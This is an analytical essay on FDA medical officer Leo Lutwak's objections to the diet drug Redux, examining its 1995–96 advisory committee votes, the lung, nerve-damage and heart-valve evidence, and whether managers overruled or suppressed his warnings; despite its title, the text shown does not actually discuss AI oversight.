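# Leo Lutwak's Objections to the Diet Drug Redux and Their Lessons for AI Oversight

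## How Redux was reviewed, approved and withdrawn

Leo Lutwak (1928–2006) was an American endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones, who worked on obesity for most of his career and taught at Cornell University before joining the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1989. He became the FDA's lead reviewer of Redux, a diet pill that the agency approved in April 1996. Its makers withdrew it in September 1997, after doctors found leaking heart valves in people who had taken it or a close chemical relative. Lutwak had argued against the drug, but mostly for other reasons. The case is relevant to how AI companies and the bodies that oversee them handle internal safety objections.

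### The drug and the companies

Redux was the brand name of dexfenfluramine. An older diet drug, fenfluramine (brand name Pondimin), is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and Redux contained only the right-handed one, which is the one that suppresses appetite. Both drugs act on serotonin, a chemical messenger that dampens hunger, among many other effects. In Frontline's *Leo Lutwak, M.D.*, an interview that the American public-television series recorded in 2002, Lutwak said he counted the side effects of both together because he considered them the same drug. But Interneuron's *Form 10-K* (1997), the annual report of the company that held the US rights to Redux, describes dexfenfluramine as "a separate drug".

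The FDA had approved Pondimin in 1973 for courses of a few weeks, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997). It sold poorly at first. It made people drowsy and low, and many quit after a few days. Sales rose after 1992, when published reports suggested that fenfluramine worked better alongside phentermine, an amphetamine-like appetite suppressant on the market since 1959. The FDA never approved the combination, which became famous as fen-phen, but American doctors may legally prescribe approved drugs in unapproved ways. In 1996 they wrote more than 18 million fen-phen prescriptions, according to Fackelmann's *Diet Drug Debacle* (1997) in the magazine Science News.

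Les Laboratoires Servier, a Paris company, discovered dexfenfluramine. Much of the early work on it as a diet drug took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Judith and Richard Wurtman studied its effect on carbohydrate cravings. MIT patented that use in 1980 and licensed it to Servier the next year, as MIT News' *FDA approval expected for obesity drug* recounts. The Wurtmans then co-founded Interneuron Pharmaceuticals, a small Massachusetts firm that licensed the US rights back from Servier. Interneuron gave the marketing to Wyeth-Ayerst, a subsidiary of American Home Products, which already made and sold Pondimin. Interneuron would earn royalties of up to 12 percent of sales, Servier would earn slightly less, and Wyeth-Ayerst would keep the rest.

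### Who decides at the FDA

Lutwak was a medical officer, a physician who reviews a company's clinical data and gives an opinion on whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The medical officer does not decide whether to approve the drug. Above Lutwak was Solomon Sobel, director of the division of metabolic and endocrine drugs, who would ordinarily have signed the approval letter. Sobel's superior, James Bilstad, signed for Redux instead, Willman (2000) reported in *REDUX* in the Los Angeles Times. David Kessler, then the commissioner, headed the whole agency.

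For a contested drug, the FDA can also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, mostly academics. The committee hears from the company and its critics in public and then votes. The FDA usually follows the vote but is not required to.

The company and the FDA negotiate the drug's label last. The company drafts the text for doctors and patients, FDA staff propose changes, and the two sides work through it line by line. The FDA does not approve a drug until they have agreed on every word, so reviewers who have lost the argument over approval can still press their concerns through the label. The strongest warning they can request is a boxed warning (or "black box"), a bordered notice at the top of the label.

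Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay a user fee with each application, and in return the FDA aims to finish its reviews within six months or a year. A refusal meets the target as well as an approval, although Willman (2000) quotes FDA staff who felt that the pressure was to approve. Redux was not approved quickly. FDA's *Determination of Regulatory Review Period for Purposes of Patent Extension; REDUX* (1997) gives the time from application to approval as 1,072 days.

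### The refusal and the first committee meeting

Interneuron applied for approval of Redux on May 24, 1993. The FDA turned the drug down in February 1995 with a non-approvable letter. (Some later accounts date the letter to March, but BioCentury's *Interneuron regulatory update* (1995) reported it on February 27.) According to the company, the letter raised two main issues. One was pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which in its primary form is rare and often fatal. The other was neurotoxicity, or damage to nerve cells.

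A company can still win approval after a letter of this kind. BioWorld (1995) reported that Interneuron replied in May 1995 with two new studies, one on lung disease in Europe and one on possible brain effects in people. The FDA then took the application to its Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee, which met on September 28, 1995, and argued for almost ten hours.

The drug's effectiveness left little to argue about. Interneuron presented 18 trials with about 2,300 patients, 800 of them American. All 18 were double-blind, meaning neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. Seventeen showed statistically significant weight loss, according to The Pharma Letter's *Interneuron data on dexfenfluramine*.

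The weight loss was modest. BioCentury's *Dexfenfluramine data* (1993) reports a trial of three doses in which patients on 15 milligrams twice a day, later the approved dose, lost an average of 11 pounds in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 4. The gap did not widen much over a longer period. In The Spokesman-Review's *FDA Approves First Anti-Obesity Drug In 22 Years* (1996), Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, who opposed the drug, put its average advantage over dieting alone at 7.5 pounds. The same article gives more favorable figures from the FDA. Of patients who lost at least 4 pounds in their first month on the drug, six in ten went on to lose up to a tenth of their weight within the year, compared with three in ten on diet and exercise. But this seems to compare the drug's early responders with all dieters, which would favor the drug.

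The lung evidence came from Europe, where dexfenfluramine had been on sale for ten years. Servier's own survey of that period had found 101 cases of primary pulmonary hypertension among some 10 million patients, according to a report from the meeting in BioWorld, a biotechnology trade newspaper. The cardiologist Stuart Rich told the committee that half of the people with the disease die within about three years. Gerald Faich, a consultant to Interneuron, estimated 9.6 deaths per million patients and called the risk low. A count like Servier's can only be a minimum, since it misses unreported cases, and Lutwak later cited an estimate that regulators hear of only about a tenth of adverse events. The separate European study was better suited to measuring the risk. It was a case-control study, in which researchers compare what people with the disease had taken beforehand with what people without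 it had taken. Its early results suggested a raised risk among users of appetite suppressants as a group.

The evidence of nerve damage came from animals, and the two sides disagreed about how to interpret it. George Ricaurte, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, and six colleagues had injected squirrel monkeys, rats and mice with dexfenfluramine twice daily for four days. Fourteen months later the monkeys still had large depletions of serotonin in parts of the brain, and at 17 months they had strikingly fewer of the nerve fibres that carry it. Richard Wurtman objected to the dose, telling BioWorld in 1994 that the monkeys had received 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and his human patients 0.3, a 33-fold difference. Ricaurte said the animal doses were "not far from" human ones. A monkey needs perhaps ten times as much of the drug per kilogram as a person before it eats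 less, and the harmful dose in monkeys was only about twice the dose that reduced their eating. The margin of safety therefore looks much narrower when doses are compared by their effects than when they are compared in milligrams per kilogram.

At the September meeting, Mark Molliver, also of Johns Hopkins, showed slides of a dense field of nerve endings that had almost disappeared after four doses. The cell bodies survived and grew new endings within months, but the new endings were tangled and swollen. Robert Moore of the University of Pittsburgh, a paid consultant to Interneuron, answered that the drug blocked serotonin's action without destroying the neurons, and that rodents had cleared it within six months.

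The committee voted 7 to 1 that dexfenfluramine appeared useful against obesity, and 5 to 3 that doubts about its long-term safety should prevent approval. Robert Sherwin, a professor of medicine at Yale, explained the majority's position. "I'm not convinced there are toxic effects," he said, but he did not think the company had proved the drug safe over the long term.

Three members had left early, and accounts differ about their votes. Robinson (1995), writing in BioWorld a few days later, described officials working out how to obtain the votes in a way that nobody could challenge. Lutwak remembered the members leaving their votes behind. Bilstad reopened the question later that day because, he said, at least one member had misunderstood its wording, but he no longer had a quorum. According to Time's *The New Miracle Drug?*, he considered polling the absent members by telephone, but the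 agency's lawyers advised him not to. The FDA called a second meeting instead.

### The second meeting and the approval

The committee met again for one afternoon, on November 16, 1995, in what FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings; Amendment of Notice* (1995) describes as a follow-up to the September session. The main new item was an 18-month study of 72 patients. Interneuron's researchers compared people who took the recommended dose for six months with people on placebo, measuring mood, depressive symptoms and cognitive function during and after treatment. They found no harm on any of these measures. Lutwak himself told the committee that the study gave a "reassuring lack of evidence of neurotoxicity", according to Pink Sheet's *Interneuron Dexfenfluramine Cognitive Study Finds No Evidence of Neurotoxicity*.

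Others in the room thought the sample too small and the tests of cognition perhaps not robust enough, The Pharma Letter reported. The sample was indeed too small to detect uncommon effects reliably. If the drug harmed one patient in a hundred, a group of 72 patients all taking it would include no harmed patient about half the time, and some of the 72 in this study were on placebo. Tests of mood and thinking also could not show whether nerve endings had changed. Ricaurte had said in 1994 that any effects on behaviour would probably be subtle and might take years to appear. The study was decent evidence against a common, obvious harm within 18 months, but little evidence against rarer, subtler or later ones.

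This time the committee voted 6 to 5 for approval. It also asked for further studies once the drug was on sale, and Interneuron agreed. In December a group of neuroscientists, including Ricaurte, urged the FDA to wait for better data on the human brain.

The FDA approved Redux on April 29, 1996. "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," Bilstad said. The approval covered people with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, or at least 27 if they also had a problem such as diabetes or high blood pressure. It set no limit on how long they could take the drug, although the label noted that nobody had tested it for more than a year. The label described the lung risk in bold type but did not include the boxed warning Lutwak had wanted.

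Pink Sheet's *Redux returning to FDA advisory committee in November* lists two follow-up studies that the approval required: one on how the body absorbs the drug with and without food, and one on neuropsychological function. Interneuron's spokesman told BioWorld that the FDA did not require any, which looks wrong. The neuropsychological study addressed the question that had split the committee, but Wyeth-Ayerst and the FDA did not agree on a protocol for it until August 1997, 16 months after approval, according to Public Citizen's *Consumer Group Sues FDA to Release Research Protocol for Banned Diet Drug* (1998).

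Wyeth-Ayerst launched Redux in June 1996, and doctors were soon writing an average of 65,000 new prescriptions a week. In August, the final report of the European lung study raised the estimated risk for people who used appetite suppressants for three months or more from about nine times that of non-users to about 23 times. Wyeth-Ayerst and Interneuron (1996) wrote to doctors about the new estimate and began revising the label.

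### The heart-valve reports

Redux was withdrawn because of damage to heart valves, which was neither of the dangers the committee had argued over. In December 1994 Pam Ruff, who took ultrasound pictures of hearts at a medical centre in Fargo, North Dakota, noticed two fairly young women with leaking heart valves, which are rare before the age of 50. Both had taken fen-phen. The cardiologists she asked put it down to chance, but she kept a file, which grew to 20 women over the next two years. Eventually one of the cardiologists, Jack Crary, became alarmed by a patient of his own, reviewed Ruff's cases and telephoned the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Heidi Connolly, a cardiologist there, remembered a fen-phen patient whose valves had looked glistening white to the surgeon, as they do after injury by ergotamine, a migraine drug that resembles serotonin. Together the two groups assembled 24 cases.

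Lutwak received a stack of the Fargo reports in April 1997, when Redux had been on sale for less than a year. He found it extraordinary that so many came from a single clinic. He wrote a memo, and the FDA asked the company for more information. In June, others at the agency learned that the Mayo Clinic had an article forthcoming, and senior management took over the matter. On July 8, the Mayo researchers announced their findings and the FDA, which by then had 33 reports, alerted doctors. FDA (1997) cautioned that there was no conclusive evidence of cause and effect. Wyeth-Ayerst then put boxed warnings on Pondimin and Redux, according to Seachrist in BioWorld.

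The alert covered people who were already ill, so the FDA also gathered heart scans from five centres that had examined users of the drugs without symptoms. Of 291 patients, most of whom had taken fen-phen and only a few Redux, about 30 percent had abnormal heart valves. The agency gave the companies these figures on Friday, September 12, 1997. On Monday, September 15, the companies withdrew Redux and Pondimin at the agency's request, as FDA (1997) announced that day. Phentermine stayed on sale. The follow-up study of neuropsychological function, which had begun less than a month earlier, stopped when Redux was withdrawn.

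The approval remained in effect for another nine years. In 2006 Interneuron, by then renamed Indevus, asked the FDA to cancel it, and wrote that the company now considered the drug's balance of risk and benefit unfavourable. FDA's *Indevus Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2007) records that the cancellation took effect on January 30, 2007.

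## Two readings of the approval: a warning overridden or a warning weighed

By 2006 the company behind Redux had concluded that the drug's benefits did not justify its risks, a view Lutwak says he held before the FDA approved it. People who have written about the case disagree over whether the agency should have seen this in April 1996. Some think FDA managers overrode sound warnings from their own staff about a drug with a large potential market. Others think the managers weighed the warnings and made a close decision, which went wrong for a reason nobody had predicted.

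Managers overrule an objection when they hear it and decide against it. They suppress it when they hide or alter it, keep it from people who need it, or punish its author. Critics of the Redux approval often make both charges at once, but the evidence for the two differs considerably.

### What Lutwak and Sobel objected to

Lutwak thought the drug did little. He showed the advisory committee that patients on it lost about 3 kilograms more than patients on placebo, according to *Dangerous Prescription* (2003), a documentary for which Frontline interviewed him. Stuart Rich, the cardiologist who testified about lung disease, said that a 300-pound person could expect to weigh 291 pounds after a year on the drug.

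Lutwak set two dangers against this. He told Frontline that his first complaints were about mental effects, because the side-effect reports contained a surprising number of mood changes, rages and memory lapses. Then he noticed pulmonary hypertension, which looked more common in the reports than on Pondimin's label. He summed up his view for Willman as "low effectiveness and very high risk for neurotoxicity and pulmonary hypertension". He accepted that the lung disease was still uncommon, but argued that "when the safety is questionable, it requires an awful lot of efficacy", and that losing a few pounds did not justify even a small chance of a fatal disease.

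Sobel, Lutwak's division director, had a different worry. Willman reports that Sobel doubted Redux worked and refused to sign the approval letter. Sobel told Bilstad that if he wanted to approve the drug, "he should sign on it", and Bilstad did. Sobel's refusal is strong evidence that the division did not want to take responsibility for the decision. His doubt is harder to defend, given the trial results. Perhaps he meant that the effect was too small to matter, which would bring his view close to Lutwak's.

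Public Citizen wanted the FDA to wait until somebody had assessed the risk of nerve damage in people. *Dexfenfluramine*, the group's list of its work on the drug, dates its letter asking for a delay to April 29, 1996, the day of the approval.

### How a vote against became a vote for

Critics focus most on the seven weeks between the two committee meetings. Biddle (1996), a journalist who wrote about the approval six months later, traced the trouble back to December 1993, when six neuroscientists warned Kessler about brain damage in animals. Sobel answered that their cautions justified "more extensive examination" and agreed that a special panel should study the data. The FDA never created the panel. Its staff also left the animal research out of the papers they sent to committee members before the September meeting, so the testimony that day surprised the members. Sobel's deputy, Gloria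 Troendle, took responsibility and called the omission inadvertent. Troendle helped to run the division that backed Lutwak, so the lapse does not fit the story of careful reviewers and careless managers.

The November meeting clashed with the annual conference of the Society for Neuroscience in San Diego. Mark Molliver, who had shown the slides of vanished nerve endings in September, told Biddle that FDA staff first said the meeting was on November 17. He reserved a flight back, but a week before the meeting they "disinvited" him. Lewis Seiden of the University of Chicago, another critic, said he was never officially invited. According to Biddle, Interneuron would accept only November 16. The company also sent a board member, former secretary of state Alexander Haig, and Time reports that people saw his presence as high-pressure lobbying.

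Bilstad had also changed the question. In September the members voted separately on effectiveness and safety, but in November they voted once on both together, so they could not record a separate view that the drug was unsafe.

In *Keeping Science on Top in Drug Evaluation* (2007), an essay in the New England Journal of Medicine, Avorn complains that the second meeting included "no important new data". That is a little harsh, since the 72-patient study was new, though small. He adds that several sceptical committee members could not attend, whereas Biddle and Time mention only outside experts as absent.

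A single vote decided the second meeting, so one member's later testimony matters. Roger Illingworth of Oregon Health Sciences University testified in 1999 that he would not have voted for approval if he had known more, according to The Star-Ledger's *Federal Probes Review Approvals Of Diet Drugs* (1999). He mentioned a letter from a prominent lung specialist who was concerned about the drug. The newspaper's sources said nobody had circulated it to the committee. This is the nearest thing to suppression in the approval, although the article does not report who held the letter back or whether anyone did so on purpose. But the committee had heard about the lung risk itself from Rich, and Illingworth testified after the drug was withdrawn, when it was easy to regret the vote.

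### The fight over the box

After losing the argument over approval, Lutwak and his colleagues tried to get a boxed warning. Lutwak told Frontline that the company resisted through repeated meetings, brought legal arguments, and that "the company dominated". Joseph Mahady, a senior Wyeth executive, later testified that Wyeth accepted boxed warnings where they were appropriate, but that sacrificing sales merely to get an approval with a box was "not a responsible action".

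The reporter Alicia Mundy, who published a book on the lawsuits in 2001, explained in Salon's *The poison pill* (2001) that doctors who see a boxed warning assume they should not prescribe the drug unless it treats something like cancer or AIDS. She said a diet pill with such a warning "probably would not have sold very well".

Willman reports that one securities firm expected Redux to bring in $1.8 billion within four years, though actual sales came to $255.3 million before the withdrawal. Cohen (2003), in *Fen Phen Nation*, puts the marketing campaign at $52 million. According to The Star-Ledger, Pondimin was facing competition from generic copies, while Redux had several years of patent protection left. These figures give the company an obvious motive for fighting the boxed warning, but they are weaker evidence about Bilstad, who had no reported stake in the sales.

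### Charges against the company

Lutwak himself called the company "the principal villain". In January 1998 he complained in a memo to other FDA officials that the agency had not received certain data about brain damage. "My questions are who knew what and when?" he wrote, as quoted in The Star-Ledger. When the newspaper published its article in September 1999, the FBI and the FDA's criminal investigators were making preliminary inquiries into the approval. American Home Products, Wyeth's parent, denied concealing anything from regulators.

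Mundy's case also rests largely on the company's conduct. She obtained an FDA official's record of a telephone call with Bobby Sandage, a company executive. Salon reports that, according to the record, Sandage revealed that the company knew of the drug's dangers and had considered withdrawing its application, but had not because the cost would have been ruinous. She also says that in March 1997 Wyeth overwrote the first 13 reports of valve disease from Fargo in its database, and later restored them. In *Dispensing With The Truth*, she quotes a Wyeth administrator who complained in October 1996 about refunds to "fat people worried about a silly lung problem".

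The memo about refunds is ugly, but it came months after the approval and shows one employee's attitude. The Sandage call would matter much more if the record of it is accurate. Even then, it would mean that the company withheld something from the FDA, not that FDA managers silenced their reviewer. Without the data, the agency could have judged honestly and still been wrong.

### The reassignment

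The charge that the FDA punished Lutwak depends on his own account. He told Frontline that after the withdrawal he was "trivialized" and moved from the subjects he knew best to work he found dull. He gave no date and did not say who ordered the move. Moving him after the withdrawal could not have affected the drug's approval, but it could easily discourage the next reviewer who has doubts from raising them.

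Lutwak later clashed with the FDA over Rezulin, a diabetes drug, rather than Redux. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging that the HHS Implement and Enforce the Code of Ethics* (2000) complains that the agency summoned him and a colleague, Robert Misbin, before an internal affairs committee over their opposition to the drug. The letter still places Lutwak in the metabolic and endocrine division, so whatever the reassignment involved, it seems to have left him there, or at least not kept him out for long.

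### Willman's seven drugs

Willman presented Redux as part of a pattern. His series, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2001, examined seven drugs that the FDA had approved since 1993 and that their makers had later withdrawn. He concluded that the agency had approved all seven while disregarding danger signs or blunt warnings from its own specialists. Doctors and others had reported the drugs as suspected causes of 1,002 deaths, 123 of them involving Redux. He explains that such a report does not prove that the drug caused the death.

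The closest parallel to Redux is Duract, a painkiller that Wyeth-Ayerst also made. FDA reviewers wanted a boxed warning about liver damage, the company objected, and senior officials let the drug go on sale without it. Seven months later, after reports of severe liver damage, the FDA and the company added the warning, and the drug was off the market within another few months.

But the seven cases differ. The FDA clearly suppressed John Gueriguian's review of Rezulin. It took him off the job after the manufacturer complained about his language, purged his review from its files and kept it from the advisory committee. With Propulsid, a heartburn drug, the medical officer had noticed heart-rhythm problems but recommended approval himself. Lutwak's case falls between these two, because he lost the argument but had made it to his managers and spoken before the committee. Willman's opening article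 makes the Redux decision sound starker than it was by saying the drug was approved "despite an advisory committee's vote against it". It leaves out the committee's second vote, which appears only in the later case study.

We also can't tell from seven failures alone how much a reviewer's objection is worth. The FDA approved hundreds of new drugs in those years, and we would need to count the ones that reviewers opposed but that turned out fine. A Public Citizen survey from late 1998 is a starting point. According to Public Citizen's letter, FDA medical officers described 27 cases in which the agency had approved a drug they thought it should refuse. The letter does not include the number of those drugs that later proved dangerous.

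### The FDA's defence

Bilstad defended the second meeting by pointing to the confusion over the September question. He told Biddle that the FDA had meant the safety vote as a judgment of risk against benefit. His defence has some merit, because a committee that finds a drug effective and its safety unproven has not yet decided whether the benefit makes up for the uncertainty about safety. Yet the question, as Willman quotes it, was whether the evidence of safety was "not sufficient to warrant approval", which is fairly close to asking for a decision. The Star-Ledger adds that Bilstad put the matter again to the five members still in the room and that they favoured approval by 3 to 2. If so, he had grounds to think the committee was split and to expect a different result next time.

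Bilstad said the missing neuroscientists had already presented their case, had no new findings, and had left a transcript for the members to read. Woodcock, Bilstad's superior, conceded in a letter that the meeting was "somewhat unusual" but wrote that moving it would have delayed the review excessively. This is a decent answer for the old evidence, but not for the new study, because the critics best placed to question that study never got to discuss it before the committee.

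The FDA argued that obesity kills, and reports at the time put the toll at 300,000 Americans a year. A rare lung disease looked like an acceptable risk by comparison. The weak step, according to Avorn, was that the company claimed modest weight loss would reduce diabetes and heart disease across the population but had no trial showing that Redux achieved this. The managers were therefore weighing a benefit they had inferred against a risk that researchers had measured.

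They also relied on experience. Bilstad told Time that after so much use in Europe, it was "highly unlikely" that any significant toxicity had escaped notice. Kessler called the approval "a close call" and said that Bilstad had made it. He told Biddle that the agency took comfort from twenty years of fenfluramine use, since Redux was "really not a new drug". This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded, because few Americans had taken Pondimin before the fen-phen years. The European record was larger, but regulators had not learned of the valve damage from it either.

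The FDA knew about the lung study when it approved Redux. In August 1996, Wyeth-Ayerst and Interneuron told doctors that the study's preliminary data had been reviewed before the approval. Woodcock said that officials discussed a boxed warning with the company and decided it "was not warranted", and that the label gave the risk in bold type. She did not explain to Willman why bold type was enough. By the summer of 2000, after two more drug withdrawals, she was saying that the FDA could not rely on labels alone to address safety concerns. That weakens her defence of the bold type. It also weakens Lutwak's belief that a box "might have saved lives", though a box is much harder to overlook.

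Woodcock also claimed that before Redux went on sale "there was no hint" of valve damage. But Lutwak told Frontline that he had kept a tally of heart problems at his desk and asked about leaking valves, and that the company blamed other medicines or pulmonary hypertension. After the Mayo Clinic's findings, he went back to older reports, mostly European, and found valve disease described in attachments whose cover sheets listed another diagnosis. If he was right, there were hints in the files. But he apparently hadn't made much of them before the approval, since he named only nerve damage and lung disease when he described his objections to Willman in 2000. Woodcock's statement is probably a fair account of what officials understood, though it is less accurate about what their files contained.

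The physician Sally Satel defended the weighing of risks more than she defended the FDA. In *When Shedding Pounds Meant Courting Danger* (Satel, 2001), her Wall Street Journal review of Mundy's book, she accepts that the concern about heart valves was well founded and lists the approval of Redux over staff reservations among the possible causes of the disaster. She complains that Mundy wrote a story of villains, with no discussion of the trade-offs in any new drug, and excused the clinics that handed out fen-phen to people who wanted to look better in a bathing suit. A risk that is tolerable for someone dangerously obese may be foolish for someone 20 pounds overweight. But the clinics were public knowledge by April 1996. Biddle reports more than half a million new fen-phen prescriptions in 1995, up from about 64,000 in 1992. Officials could foresee that Redux would reach the same customers,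 which was a reason to want a stronger warning.

### What Lutwak recommended, and when

The best evidence of Lutwak's advice would be the reviews he wrote for the FDA's file on the drug, NDA 20-344. Willman and Frontline quote their interviews with him, four and six years after the approval, rather than those reviews. The New York Sun's obituary, *Leo Lutwak, 78, FDA Whistleblower on Fen-Phen*, says he found the drug's risks greater than its benefits, but it doesn't quote a document either. So the claim that he formally opposed approval, and any date for it, comes from later recollections.

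The surviving records from the time are more qualified. According to BioCentury, the FDA raised the same two risks in its February 1995 refusal, which fits his account but doesn't show what he wrote. Biddle reports that during the hearings that autumn he called neurotoxicity "a wide open question". Pink Sheet recorded that he found the 72-patient study reassuring at the November meeting. The two remarks are compatible, but neither suggests that he thought the matter was "an open-shut case", as he called it in 2002.

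By then he misremembered some details. He told Frontline that the European lung study was in print before the second meeting, but it came out nine months after it. He also said that the company did not present on the neuropsychiatric concerns at that meeting, although nerve damage was the meeting's main subject, and that he had heard no additional evidence of safety.

A bigger complication is the documentary narrator's claim that, before the second meeting, Lutwak had agreed to support approval as long as restrictions severely limited the number of people who might get the drug. The narrator adds that the FDA never adopted some of these restrictions. Frontline does not list them or give a source. But if this is correct, by November 1995 Lutwak was arguing about the terms of approval rather than against it, and losing the boxed warning mattered more to his case than losing the vote.

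Lutwak also spoke well of his treatment during the review. He said his division director and the deputy "backed me up on this all the way", and nobody pressed him to drop the case. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that after objecting to the company's second chance, he felt "enough heat" to see that his opinions would be disregarded. He did not say when he felt it, and being disregarded is different from being told to keep quiet. The FDA even approved his trip to warn Florida's medical board about Pondimin. Minutes after he spoke, a more senior FDA official recommended fen-phen to the same audience. Lutwak did not name the man, but the description fits Michael Weintraub, who wrote the 1992 study that made the combination popular. FindLaw's *What's The "Skinny" on Fen-Phen?* lists Weintraub as a director of drug evaluation at the agency. The FDA let both men speak, but Lutwak noticed that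 it promoted the other official.

Near the end of the interview he conceded that managers who had put off a decision "until they had harder evidence" might have been right. He seems to have meant the decision to withdraw the drugs in 1997, so this was not an endorsement of the approval. He also admitted that he was too close to the case to be free of conflict, and Frontline notes that plaintiffs' lawyers in the diet-drug lawsuits had since retained him. The plaintiffs were suing the company, and a picture of honest regulators whom the company had misled would have suited them, so his kind words about the FDA do not deserve extra trust as admissions against his own side.

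## What the evidence says where the two readings part

Vote counts, medical studies and court papers are better evidence than the recollections of Lutwak and his managers, which settle little. They help with three disputed points: why the FDA called a second committee meeting, whether the harm that followed was the harm FDA reviewers had warned about, and whether money or deadlines drove the decision.

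### Why the FDA called a second meeting

Eight members voted on safety in September, 5 to 3 against the drug, so the three who left early had probably already voted, as Lutwak remembered. If so, the missing votes were theirs on the question Bilstad reopened later that day, when the remaining five members reportedly voted 3 to 2 for approval.

If nobody had changed sides, the three members who now favoured approval were the same three who had voted for the drug earlier, and all three absentees were opponents. A full count would have gone 5 to 3 against. If one member had switched after the misunderstanding that Bilstad described, the committee was split 4 to 4. A majority for approval required at least two members to change their minds. BioWorld reported that the committee "deadlocked" on whether the benefits outweighed the risk of lung disease, which fits a tie. The vote was incomplete, but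 the full committee probably did not have a majority for approval.

The FDA's first idea was to telephone three committee members for the missing answers. This supports the innocent explanation, because the calls would have given Interneuron no chance to present anything new. The agency also didn't need a favourable vote, since it could have approved the drug against the committee's advice.

But the November vote took place under different conditions. Eleven members voted, three more than in September, and the question was worded differently. They had heard a new company study, and the neuroscientists who had testified against the drug in September were absent. The new study may still have changed nobody's mind, because the 6 to 5 result is what three extra supporters would have produced if all eight earlier voters had kept their September positions.

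The FDA had a legitimate reason to consult its advisers again, and it did so in a way that helped the company. A roll call from each meeting would show which advisers changed their vote and which were new. The agency's correspondence with Interneuron would show how much influence the company had over the date of the second meeting.

### The lung disease

*Appetite-Suppressant Drugs and the Risk of Primary Pulmonary Hypertension* (Abenhaim, Moride and colleagues, 1996) compared 95 patients with the disease, from 35 hospital centres in France, Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands, with 355 controls from general practices. The controls were matched to the patients by age, sex and how often they saw a doctor. Specialists checked the diagnoses without knowing which patients had taken diet pills. Interviewers who did not know the study's main hypotheses then asked about past drug use.

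Thirty-two percent of the patients had taken appetite suppressants before their symptoms began, compared with 7 percent of the controls. After adjusting for weight, smoking and other factors, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 6.3, which for a disease this rare means that users were about six times as likely as non-users to develop it. The ratio was 1.8 for people who had taken the drugs for three months or less, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and 23.1 for those who had taken them longer. The second figure is based on only 18 patients and 5 controls, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 6.9 to 77.7, but even 6.9 would be a large effect.

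Mervyn Deitel, a Toronto doctor, objected that the controls should have been obese too, because very obese people already have higher rates of pulmonary hypertension. Abenhaim and colleagues had instead adjusted for obesity statistically, and their result was similar with and without the adjustment. The researchers also worried that patients might remember their pills better than healthy people do. But slightly more controls reported taking a fenfluramine than sales figures had suggested, so poor recall among the controls probably doesn't explain the result. Servier helped pay for the study, which makes a result this bad for the company easier to believe. A later North American study also linked the disease to the fenfluramines and to no other appetite suppressant it covered, according to Eating Disorders Review's *Appetite Suppressants and Pulmonary Hypertension*.

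The committee had to weigh this disease against the deaths that weight loss might prevent. Interneuron's consultant had put the risk at 9.6 deaths per million patients. The drug's advocates thought it might save some 200 lives a year, although BioWorld does not report how many users they had in mind. If they meant 200 per million users, the drug would save about 21 people for each one it killed. Two million Americans eventually took Redux, according to Bechtle (2000), *Brown v. American Home Products Corporation*, the federal court opinion approving a settlement of the diet-drug lawsuits. If the advocates meant 200 among all American users, and there were two million of them, the drug would save 100 per million, or about 10 for each death.

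The 1996 study changes the estimate of how many people the drug would kill. Normally one or two people per million develop the disease each year. Multiplying that rate by the study's figure of 23 gives 23 to 46 cases per million long-term users per year, the estimate that Wyeth-Ayerst (1996) sent to doctors that December. The disease eventually kills almost everyone who has it, so it is reasonable to count each case as a death. At 200 lives saved per million, the drug would still save four to nine people for each one it killed. At 100 per million, it would save two to four.

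The new estimate was two to five times the committee's figure, probably because the two figures were based on different kinds of use. Servier had counted cases among everyone who took the drug, and Abenhaim and colleagues noted that Europeans had very little experience with long-term use. The FDA approved Redux with no limit on how long patients could take it.

The estimate of 200 lives saved per million patients is the least reliable number, because no trial had counted deaths, but it can be checked roughly. If obesity killed 300,000 of nearly 60 million obese Americans each year, that was about 5,000 per million. Redux would have had to prevent 4 percent of those deaths to save 200 people, but only about 1 percent to offset the highest estimate of lung deaths. That is believable for a severely obese patient with diabetes. Among people who wanted to lose ten pounds, there were hardly any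 such deaths to prevent, and Abenhaim and colleagues found no sign that the drugs were safer for lighter people, though they had little data on this.

So Lutwak was right about the risk to the lungs, which was higher than the committee had heard. This alone doesn't show that the FDA should have refused Redux to very obese people. A long trial comparing deaths on Redux and on placebo could have answered that question, but nobody ran one.

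### Nerve damage

The evidence on brain damage hardly changed after the approval. McCann and colleagues reviewed the animal research in the Journal of the American Medical Association in August 1997. *Fenfluramine and Dexfenfluramine Withdrawn from Market* (Elliott and Chan, 1997) cites the review for the point that the harmful doses in animals were similar to human doses. Nobody had shown the same damage in people.

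Wyeth-Ayerst gave doctors a milder account. It said the animals had about ten times as much of the drug in their brains as human patients did, and that the changes generally reversed, though they lasted over a year in one study of three animals. Both accounts can be true because one compares doses and the other compares drug levels in the brain. Brain levels are the more direct measure, but that figure came from the company selling the drug.

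Lutwak's warning about nerve damage has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The follow-up study that the FDA had required ended within weeks of starting. Brain scans comparing former long-term users with similar people who never took the drugs would test the warning better than any questionnaire about mood.

### The heart valves

The 24 patients from the Mayo Clinic and Fargo were all women who had taken fen-phen for about a year on average. Twenty had symptoms, eight also had pulmonary hypertension, and five needed surgery to replace damaged valves. Connolly and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not estimate the risk. But the damage was very unusual. Kolata (1997), in *2 Popular Diet Pills Linked to Problems With Heart Valves*, quotes the cardiologist Jeffrey Isner, who had seen one such patient in 20 years. The FDA soon had reports of valve disease in four people who had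 taken Redux without any other diet drug.

The agency's survey of people without symptoms, in which about 30 percent had abnormal scans, also lacked a comparison group. The FDA called the figure much higher than expected. But as Bechtle explains, ultrasound is sensitive enough to find slight leaks in most healthy people. The FDA's definition left out the slightest leaks, but some people who never took diet pills also meet it. Only studies that compare users with similar non-users, with scans read by people who don't know who took the drugs, can show how much the drugs added to the rate of abnormal scans.

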